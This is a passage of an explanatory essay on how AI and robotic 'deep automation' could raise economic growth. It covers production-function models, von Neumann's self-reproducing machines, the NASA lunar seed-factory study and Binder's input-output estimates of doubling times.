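# Deep automation through AI and robotics: how far productive capacity could grow, and what that would mean for economies and for security between states

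## What is deep automation, and why might it change how much the world can produce?

Deep automation is a state of the economy in which AI and machines do nearly all the work, cognitive and physical, including making and maintaining the machines. No economy runs this way today. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, uses the phrase in *Toward deep automation*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects. Interest in the prospect rests largely on the fact that people can manufacture machines but not workers.

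If a country doubled the number of its factories next year, it would produce far less than twice as many goods, because it wouldn't have the workers to staff the new ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as the reason today's economies invest so little in growth. Consumption takes about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could staff the factories, and the factories could make the robots, extra factories would be worth building, and a much larger share of each year's output could go into increasing the next year's.

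### Terms and arithmetic

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Capital is what people make in order to produce other things, such as factories, machine tools, chips and power plants. Labour is the work people do. Together with energy, they determine an economy's productive capacity, the quantity of goods and services it could produce in a year with what it already has. Each addition of capital to a fixed workforce raises output by less than the one before. A second lathe helps a machinist a little, and a fifth hardly helps at all. A capable robot changes this because it is capital that does the work of labour.

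Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of capital and labour. If a firm doubles its machines and staff and makes twice as much, its total factor productivity has not changed. If it instead rearranges its production line and gets 10% more from the same machines and people, its total factor productivity has risen by 10%. Rich countries have slow-growing workforces, so they depend on this second kind of growth, which comes from new ideas and better methods. Binder argues that an economy that can build its own workers can grow by building more of them, even if its technology does not improve.

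Fast growth is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the time output takes to double. If output grows at a continuous annual rate *g*, compounding at every instant instead of once a year, it doubles in 0.693 divided by *g* years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

| Continuous growth rate | Rise over one full year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 34.7 years | 1.2 times as much |
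| 10% | 10.5% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times |
| 30% | 35% | 2.3 years | 20 times |
| 70% | 101% | 1.0 year | about 1,100 times |

At 2%, roughly the pace of a rich economy today, it makes no practical difference whether the growth rate is continuous or annual. The difference matters at the bottom of the table, where an economy growing at a continuous rate of 70% doubles in about one year, while one whose output rises 70% from one year to the next takes 1.3 years. Economists often call growth of about 30% a year or more explosive.

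### Cognitive work and physical work

Writing, programming, designing and planning are cognitive work, which an AI system can do from a data centre. Automating physical work, such as pouring the concrete for a bridge, also requires a machine at the site.

Machinery without AI has the opposite problem. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, Binder notes, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. The alternative was to have a human control the machine, as operators have done with remote manipulators for radioactive material since the late 1940s and surgeons now do in operations. Binder concludes from this record that hardware is not the main obstacle, and that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, since some of those jobs demand spatial reasoning and real-time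 control. The record supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a surgeon at a console draws on a lifetime of handling objects, and it is unclear how much of that skill an AI could learn from work done on screens.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, the research group Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. Documents and screen recordings provide plenty of data on how people do office tasks, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Developers can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas even a perfect robot design would take years to manufacture in the millions. In the meantime, AI might direct human workers, watching through cameras and advising each one. Forethought guesses that better-run firms, more productive workers and a shift of office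 staff into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. This would be a one-time gain because people can only work so efficiently, and growth could become self-reinforcing only when machines can build more machines.

Those machines need not look like people. Drexler thinks it is unrealistic to imagine humanoid robots building humanoid robots. If a product needs 1,000 separate motions, a factory could set 1,000 general-purpose robots to work in parallel, each performing the whole sequence, or it could pass the product down a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain yields 1,000 times the output for the same money. Factories already work largely this way. The expensive part is designing the specialised machines and making their components, and Drexler expects AI to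 matter most in automating that work. Forethought takes a similar view of replication, in which no single robot would copy itself, but a set of factories could do so collectively by making parts for one another's machines.

### Physical output and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the market value of what an economy produces, and the quantity of physical goods can grow much faster than GDP because of how prices change. To measure real growth, statisticians have to strip out price changes and decide how much each good should count. The United States used to value everything at the prices of a fixed base year. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* explains that this overstated growth in later years, because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices rise least or fall, and the old prices gave them too much weight. In the 1990s the US statistical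 agency therefore switched to chain-weighting (Steindel 1995), which keeps updating the weights so that a good's growth counts roughly in proportion to its current share of spending.

Suppose an economy makes only computers and oranges, with half of all spending on each. If the output of computers doubles and the output of oranges stays the same, real GDP rises by about 41%. If computers then become so cheap that they take only 2% of spending, the next doubling of computer output adds only about 1.4%, even though the physical change is at least as large as before. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological development could in principle speed up by orders of magnitude with little change in the growth of real GDP.

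*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. Those figures imply that the computing cost of a given amount of AI work fell by nearly nine-tenths each year. Computer chips followed a similar pattern for decades, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026). Each generation was so much cheaper for its performance that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while its real output grew enormously.

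Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, arguing that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price. That seems right for military power but is less clear for living standards, since a count of excavators and smelters does not show whether anybody is better off. Because physical output and GDP are different measures, one forecaster could expect the machine stock to double every year and another could expect GDP to grow by 5% without contradicting each other. Still, the kind of boom Binder describes would probably show up in GDP at the start, because investors would bid up the price of machinery and so give it more weight in the total.

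### Early versions of the idea

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. He lectured on it at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and Arthur Burks later reconstructed the lectures for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The puzzle was that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the one before, yet living organisms reproduce without becoming simpler.

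Von Neumann's solution was to imagine a machine floating in an unlimited supply of parts, with a written description of what to build. One component, A, builds whatever the description specifies. A second, B, copies descriptions. A third, C, controls the other two. It has B make two copies of the description, has A use up one of them in building the object, then attaches the other copy to the finished object and releases both. Given a description of A, B and C together, the machine produces another complete machine with its own instructions attached. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because B copies it. Von Neumann concluded that below some critical level of complexity machines can only make simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts.

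He acknowledged that his argument assumed ready-made parts and put off the question of fuel. It removed a logical objection but did not address the industrial problem of ores, smelters and power stations. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, he wanted machines that could carry out arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce. An automated economy would need machines that could do both.

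Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables (records of what each industry buys from every other), considered how automation affects workers. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he recalled that a million long-distance telephone calls had once required several thousand switchboard operators, then several hundred, and by 1979 a few dozen. Labour productivity, which Brookings (2018) defines as output per hour worked, rises sharply in such a case and becomes infinite when the last operator leaves. Leontief compared this with farm horses. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, each horse appears more productive every year until the farmer needs none. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had.

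That has not happened so far. Leontief was writing near the end of a bad decade, and Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that US unemployment fell back to 5.5% or lower several times in the three decades after 1982. Leontief also acknowledged that his comparison was limited because people, unlike horses, can reason and vote.

A 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara made the first detailed attempt to design a self-reproducing industry. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the study's report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into usable materials, and other sections would make and assemble parts, all under a canopy of solar cells. The team assumed that the seed could produce its own weight in new equipment every year.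 Its estimates of mass and power, which it called crude, were consistent with that assumption.

If the factory takes one year to set up and then doubles its output each year, output reaches about 13 million tons a year after 18 years. The study's more famous figure of some 4 billion tons, comparable to everything human industry then produced, assumes that all existing machines cooperate on the next copy, so that each one starts contributing sooner. Output then multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2. Over 18 years that difference compounds to a factor of about 280, so the assumptions behind any forecast of this type need close scrutiny.

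The study's more lasting contribution was the problem of "closure", which is whether a system can make all of its own components. Earlier work on space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90 to 96%, with the rest (microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments) shipped from Earth as "vitamin parts". Making the last few per cent as well would require the factory to process ten to a thousand times more raw material. On Earth, as the team observed, industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, but it uses human workers to do so. Deep automation would let industry make those machines without them.

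Drexler's more recent idea of implementation capacity extends beyond manufacturing. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* uses the term for everything it takes to bring a complicated system into wide use, including design, development, production, deployment and later adaptation. AI Prospects' *The Platform* discusses each of these five stages. Development here means building and testing prototypes, deployment includes transport and installation, and adaptation means changing a system in light of experience. Delays at one stage can limit the benefit of gains at another. For example, a factory that makes wind turbines in a week achieves little if each takes three years to install. Drexler expects AI to speed up all five stages, and in AI Prospects' *Rethinking Our Options* he adds that the effects will compound as better robots spread through supply chains. He gives no growth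 rate. He focuses on what people could choose to build, and argues that the prospect of abundance could weaken states' motives for conflict.

### The size of the disagreement

Binder applies a method of von Neumann's to the 2017 US input-output tables and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought, using cruder methods, also estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock would take about a year. A Nobel laureate's estimate is far lower, putting AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over a decade. Binder cites that analysis in order to reject it.

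Binder objects that this analysis in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. If so, it addresses a different question from Binder's, which assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. But many economists who accept that AI will keep improving still expect it to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth, because the tasks that are hard to automate would hold back all the others. Three extra points a year would leave output about a third higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, whereas doubling every year would multiply output by 1,024 over the same period.

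## Why would automating labour speed up growth?

Economists model growth with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from a given set of inputs. The standard one is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is a year's output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent *a* measures how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually put it at about one-third, since owners of capital receive about a third of income. If K and L both double, so does Y, because a second set of factories with a second set of workers should make as much as the first.

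If only K doubles, output rises by just 26% (2 to the power of one-third is 1.26). Doubling K again adds another 26% but takes twice as many new machines. If people invest a share *s* of output each year, and a share *d* of the capital stock wears out, the stock grows by sY − dK. With s = 0.25 and d = 0.05, once capital is worth five years' output, new machines only replace the ones that wear out, and growth from investment stops. Doubling *s* would restart growth for a while, but output would level off again about 41% higher.

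From then on, output per worker can keep rising only if technology improves. Output per worker grows at A's growth rate divided by (1 − *a*), because better technology also makes more capital worth having. If A grows by 1.33% a year and *a* is one-third, output per worker grows by 2% a year.

The economist Joseph Zeira reinterpreted this formula in 1998, treating *a* as the share of tasks that machines can do. On that interpretation, automation raises growth directly. With the same 1.33% improvement in technology, growth would be 2.7% if machines did half the tasks and 13% if they did nine-tenths. But Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries without any such rise. In their model, automated goods become so cheap that spending shifts towards whatever people still do. They simulate an economy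 in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. Extensive automation can therefore coexist with ordinary growth, as long as the remaining tasks are weak links, meaning necessary tasks that improve slowly.

### When capital does all the work

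Suppose nothing is left over. Output then depends on capital alone:

Y = bK

Here *b* is the yearly output from a dollar's worth of capital, robots included. The capital stock still grows by sY − dK, which is now sbK − dK. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sb − d. This rate doesn't depend on K, so growth no longer slows as capital accumulates.

That doesn't make it fast. With 5% of capital wearing out each year, the formula gives:

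| Output per dollar of capital (b) | Share of output invested (s) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 1/3 | 60% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 1.3 years |

Full automation leads to explosive growth only if capital is productive enough and people reinvest enough of the output. Rich countries today have roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and invest roughly a quarter of what they produce. A fully automated economy with those values would grow by about 3% a year. With the same ratio of capital to output, it would grow by only 28% a year even if it invested everything and consumed nothing.

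There are reasons to expect *b* to rise. For instance, a factory that stands idle at night for lack of staff could run around the clock. But much depends on what a machine worker costs. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how low that cost would have to be. It starts from US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, holds technology constant, and lets investors buy machine workers as well as ordinary capital. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. The paper uses an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and prices the chips needed to match it at about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough, which corresponds to a *b* of about 1.5.

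The result depends heavily on how much each machine worker costs. If matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a high-end estimate, the chips cost $150,000 and the country would have to save its entire output. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot, and adding that to the cost of every machine worker raises the required saving rate from 20% to about 83%. Many machine workers would need no body, though, and both chips and robots should get cheaper. The calculation shows that sufficiently cheap machine workers would produce explosive growth even without new technology, but not that they will be cheap enough.

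Demand could also limit growth. Unlike a growing human population, a growing machine population adds no consumers, so the same people have to find a use for the extra goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could make explosive growth harder if AI does little to speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new inventions.

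Growth can also speed up from a modest start if technology keeps improving. If *b* begins at one-third and rises by 2% a year while people keep investing a quarter of output, the economy's annual growth rate is about 5% in the first year, 14% after 35 years and 30% after 70. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call this version a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date.

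*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) derives explosive growth from a different source, the falling price of computers. Hanson gave labour an exponent of 0.25, computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while computer prices halve every two years. As long as computers only assist people, world output grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers are cheap enough to replace people, the workforce can grow as fast as investors buy computers, and growth rises to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. If people kept some jobs, so that human labour retained an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

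Hanson calls these parameter values conservative, and his exponents do add up to less than one, which works against rapid growth. But he also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready for use the moment someone pays for them. The rapid growth in his model depends mostly on the falling price of computers. If that price stayed constant, his formula would give growth of about 4.3% after the transition, no faster than before it. A robot arm contains steel, motors and gears as well as chips, so its price may not fall nearly as fast as the price of computing did in the 1990s.

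### The ideas feedback loop

The argument so far has assumed that technology improves at a fixed pace or not at all. In practice, improving it takes new ideas, which people have to produce. Unlike a machine, one idea can serve any number of factories at once. An economy that doubles its factories and workers therefore doubles its output with the ideas it already has, and if it also improves its technology, output more than doubles. It can spend the extra on more factories, workers and research.

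This loop works only if extra output can be used to increase every important input. Economists call such inputs accumulable. Capital is accumulable, but in modern economies labour is not, since richer societies don't have more children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, argues that labour used to be accumulable. Before about 1880, more output meant more food, more surviving children and eventually more people to have ideas. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, which broke the loop. AI that could do research and run factories would restore it, because extra output could be used to build more AI workers.

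Ideas are getting harder to find, which weakens the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that each doubling of research effort multiplies technology by only 2^0.32, an increase of about 25%. Whether the loop can overcome this depends on how much output rises when all the accumulable inputs double. Suppose that, with technology unchanged, output rises by a factor of 2^β. With the better technology included, it rises by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32). Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, so β has to exceed 0.68.

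If machines could replace workers everywhere and nothing else were scarce, β would be 1. Doubling the machines and the research effort would then raise output two and a half times. Fixed supplies of land or minerals would lower β, but it would fall below 0.68 only if they were very important to production. Today capital is the only major accumulable input, and β is about one-third. Even if money could buy unlimited research effort, the total would be only 0.65. This is why the standard theory doesn't predict runaway growth in an economy that relies on human workers.

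When the loop is strong enough, the equations can produce infinite output on a particular date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II growth explosion. For example, if technology's growth rate is proportional to its level and starts at 2% a year, technology doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, then after 6.25, and passes every finite level before year 50. Nobody expects infinite output, and some people reject the models on this ground. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that these could still be right about the years before they break down.

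Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion is possible with only half the tasks automated in both production and research, given suitable values for the other parameters. But this requires the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another, to be at least one. If it is lower, having plenty of some inputs or tasks cannot make up for a lack of others, so machines have to do all the tasks. They also describe two limits that would remain after complete automation. Some essential processes, such as generating power, may improve only slowly however clever the engineers are. Good ideas may also run out, because AI could be far better than human researchers at finding ideas but would not change which ideas there are to find.

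### Has the loop run before?

Advocates of the theory argue from the historical acceleration of growth. By the estimates Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the curve goes to infinity in 2047. In a version that allows for random shocks, the median first year of explosive growth is 2043.

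The early data is too weak to rely on that heavily. Researchers have reconstructed output in 5000 BCE largely from guesses about population and income, and Davidson calls the ancient figures highly uncertain. Growth did rise between 1500 and 1900, but a single slow transition around the Industrial Revolution, with roughly constant growth before and after it, could also produce that rise. Most research on very long-run growth favours some change of this kind over a smooth acceleration. Roodman's model also fits badly where the data is better, since growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than it predicts and growth since 1960 has been slower.

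A 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer offers some evidence that doesn't depend on ancient GDP. Melting ice sheets cut five regions off from one another around 10,000 BCE. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, the ranking of the five by technology matched their ranking by initial population exactly. The odds of a perfect match by chance are 1 in 120. But as Davidson notes, Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking.

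One extrapolation from historical trends has already failed. In 1998, Hanson projected that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He attached large uncertainties to the projection, but 2025 passed without any such change. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years.

Davidson attributes this steadiness to falling birth rates, which broke the loop. The timing fits, though research may also have become harder in the twentieth century for unrelated reasons. The fact that nobody has seen 30% growth doesn't make it impossible, since the same argument would have ruled out 0.3% growth before 1400 and 3% growth before 1900. But history offers no reliable way to date another acceleration, and the case that AI would cause one has to rest on the theory.

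### Modelling the transition

The equations above compare an economy before automation with one after it. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tries to model the years in between. The model has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third is a standard growth model that calculates total output, part of which people invest in more AI.

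Users of the online version choose the assumptions, including how well AI can substitute for people and how costly it is to build up capital quickly, and get yearly paths for output, consumption, investment and automation. The results are scenarios rather than a forecast, and some of the model's simplifications affect them significantly. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for the good of everyone, whereas real investors might hold back. The planner also foresees the future perfectly in the basic version, though users can add uncertainty. Epoch AI leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers the results. It also doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, so the model cannot represent software advancing much faster than robotics.

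That possibility bears on the narrower question of whether automating AI research would be enough to set off explosive growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues addressed this question in a set of slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), and developed the answer in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They divide research into sectors whose discoveries help one another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Alongside this technological loop is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite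 output within six years.

A review of the theory by Trammell and Korinek concludes that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. Korinek is also an author of the paper above. The two findings can be reconciled if the 5% is important to the result, since without it the gains from better software would not directly reach the rest of the economy. The six-year figure also assumes that the recent pace of AI progress is a good guide to how research would respond to vastly more effort.

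Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a roughly 50% chance that better AI software could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself. The estimate is about 65% for AI that improves chip designs and about 80% for AI that helps manufacture more chips. The odds rise as the process becomes more physical, presumably because building another chip factory doesn't require new ideas. All three estimates are for progress in AI, not for growth in the whole economy.

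### Objections and odds

Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can do most or all work, and judge how likely each of nine possible obstacles is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | There is room for large increases first | Unlikely |
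| Automation will be gradual | The last tasks matter most, so growth would come in a late burst | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use widely | People would keep some tasks, but probably too few | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | More machine workers would raise output anyway | Very unlikely |
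| People will prefer human services | These make up too little of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics set limits | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

The reply on gradual automation is weaker than it seems, because if output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think such a long delay is implausible, but they see general-purpose robotics as one of the more compelling reasons to expect slow progress. A late burst of growth would also require machines to eventually do the last remaining tasks.

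Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, given AI capable of nearly complete automation, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that odds below 20% would be unreasonably low. They rate nine objections as at best unlikely to be decisive, but small risks add up. If five of the objections each had a 15% chance of being decisive, independently of the others, the chance that none of the five would be decisive is 44%. They argue that the risks are correlated, because AI good enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others, and that the correlation makes explosive growth more likely. They also admit that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

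Davidson gives similar odds, with more than a one-in-three chance of explosive growth if AI can replace human workers, and more than a 10% chance of it happening this century overall. The second figure is lower because in 2021 he put the chance of developing such AI in time at a little over 30%, an estimate that now looks dated. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow over the century, because ideas will keep getting harder to find and slower population growth will limit the number of people looking for them.

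## How fast could an automated economy reproduce itself?

An economy run entirely by machines grows at sb − d, a rate that depends heavily on *b*, the yearly output from a dollar's worth of capital. Today's *b* is an average over all capital, including houses, which don't help to make more capital as lathes do. People who wanted the fastest possible growth would build lathes, steelworks and power stations rather than more houses, so today's average could be far too low for estimating that growth. The right figure depends on what each industry needs from every other, which input-output tables record.

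Binder calculated the von Neumann growth rate for the United States in a series of posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

### A two-industry example

A simple model economy makes only machinery, including robots, and energy. Making one unit of machinery a year uses up 0.3 units of energy and requires 1 unit of machinery installed as capital. Making one unit of energy a year uses up 0.1 units of machinery, such as spare parts, and requires 2 units of machinery installed as capital.

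Suppose the machinery industry makes 1 unit this year. It needs 0.3 units of energy, and nobody else uses any, so the energy industry should make 0.3 units. Producing that energy uses 0.03 units of machinery, which leaves 0.97 to install as new capital. The two industries already have 1 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.6 units of capital installed, so the economy can grow by 0.97/1.6, or about 61%, a year.

If 8% of the installed machinery wears out each year, replacing it takes another 0.13 units. Growth falls to 0.53 a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.3 years.

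The economy can grow this fast only if its two industries are the right size for each other. If both made 1 unit a year, 70% of the energy would be wasted, and the economy would have to expand 3 units of capital instead of 1.6. If it kept those proportions, it would grow at a rate of only 0.3 a year, even if nothing wore out.

### From two industries to 398

For the real economy, Binder writes the same bookkeeping as a single equation:

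x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, and *g* is the growth rate. A, D and B are matrices, square tables with a row and a column for each industry. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, A gives the dollars of each good it uses up, such as the steel that goes into cars. D gives the dollars of each good it needs that year to replace worn-out capital, and B gives the dollars of each good it must have installed as capital. The last term is new capital, since an economy growing at rate *g* has to add *g* times its existing stock each year. Household consumption and exports would normally appear too, but Binder sets both to zero to find the maximum growth rate.

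Both *x* and *g* are unknown. For most lists of outputs, no value of *g* works because the goods left over for investment come in the wrong proportions, such as too much cement and too few motors. A solution is a list whose surplus is exactly what the economy needs to grow into a slightly larger copy of itself. This is an eigenvalue problem, in which the list of outputs is the eigenvector and the growth rate is the eigenvalue. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that, when the industries all depend on one another, there is exactly one solution in which every industry produces something. In the example above, that solution is 1 unit of machinery to 0.3 of energy, with *g* = 0.61.

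Von Neumann's own model of 1937 was more general. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains that it allows one process to make several goods and several processes to make the same good. Von Neumann proved that steady growth is possible as long as every good that production uses is also produced and no process makes something from nothing. He also showed that the growth rate in such an economy equals its interest rate. If an automated economy could expand by 60% a year, its investors could earn about 60% a year, which would give them a strong reason to keep investing.

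The figures for A come from the 2017 tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which show how many dollars of each good every industry bought. For B, Binder uses the Bureau's records of the equipment and structures that businesses own, sorted into about 60 types, and matches each type to the industry that makes it, such as trucks to vehicle makers and warehouses to construction. Businesses also depend on public roads, water systems and power utilities, so Binder adds about $7 trillion for these to some $27 trillion of private capital. The figures for D are yearly losses of value, typically 10 to 20% for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures.

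The capital records are much coarser than the rest of the data. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 398 industries takes its ratio of capital to output from its group. A machine-tool maker therefore appears to need as much capital per dollar of sales as the average machinery firm. The calculation also leaves out land and treats the United States as a closed economy, so American factories would have to make the machine tools and electronics that the country now imports, at the average American ratio of capital to output.

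Binder replaces the workers with two more industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 in the central case and works around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time employees at $70,000 a year each, or roughly 10 cents of capital per dollar of yearly wages. The computing comes from servers that each hold eight AI chips and cost about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, one server can replace 130 employees, at about 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly wages. Office work needs only the computing, while manual work also needs a robot body. Binder assumes that factories like those that make cars would build the robots, using roughly the same mix of parts as machinery, electronics and vehicles.

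### The results

If machine labour is free and plants run as they do today, growth is 0.61 a year, coincidentally the same as in the two-industry example. The table shows how this rate changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions one at a time, for three ways of running the plants.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Current operation | Emergency operation | Nonstop operation |
|---|---|---|---|
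| Machine labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to install | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency operation is based on a Census Bureau survey of how much factories could produce with wartime shifts, allowing for maintenance and other normal stoppages. Nonstop operation means running 168 hours a week without stoppages, which no real plant could achieve. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, growing at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year if none of its output is consumed and doubling in between nine months and 1.2 years. These rates assume that machines wear out at the same speed however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth with free labour would be about 2.5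 percentage points lower in emergency operation and 9 points lower in nonstop operation.

Paying for robots and computing makes little difference, because they take up only a small share of output in an economy growing at the maximum rate. Robot making takes 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, while construction rises from about 5% of output to 20%, machinery from 1% to 17% and primary metals from under 1% to 7%.

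In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth in emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before the allowances for mining and delays. The doubling time rises from under eleven months to 18. This is a larger effect than Binder has also suggested in writing that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000, so the true cost could lie well outside the range that Binder tested. Growth would still be explosive at ten times the central cost, but it does depend on machine labour being cheap.

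Delays are more harmful at high growth rates. If an economy is doubling every ten months, materials that spend two years in an unfinished factory could otherwise have become more than twice as much capital. Binder accounts for this by multiplying the capital that each industry needs by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate and T is the delay in years. The delay and the growth rate depend on each other, so a computer has to solve for both together by repeated guesses. In the two-industry example without wear, a six-month delay lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.48.

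The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average delay is about half the building time, since workers install the last materials just before the factory opens. Six months therefore corresponds to a building time of about a year, which is fast by present standards but not unheard of. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* gets 0.68 a year when every industry has its own delay and 0.63 with only two categories, so the added detail hardly changes the result.

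### How much would people reinvest?

The last row of the table depends on human choices, and Binder fills it in with a standard formula from economics for how much a patient planner would save:

growth = (r − ρ)/θ

Here *r* is the maximum growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 10% a year and θ to 1.5 reproduces Binder's annual growth rates of 0.32 in emergency operation and 0.57 in nonstop operation, or doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years. The economy would then grow at a little over half its maximum rate. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2. In emergency operation, the doubling time would be 1.4 years with a θ of 1 and 2.8 years with a θ of 2.

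Nobody knows whether people would behave like this planner when returns are many times higher than any they have seen. Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Rival companies would face the same pressure. The argument seems good where rivals fear one another, but weaker for a country with no close competitor or for owners who already have more than they can use.

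An automated economy could provide more for consumers and still grow. Binder estimates that if it reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to consumers would double every 20 months.

### Other countries and rougher methods

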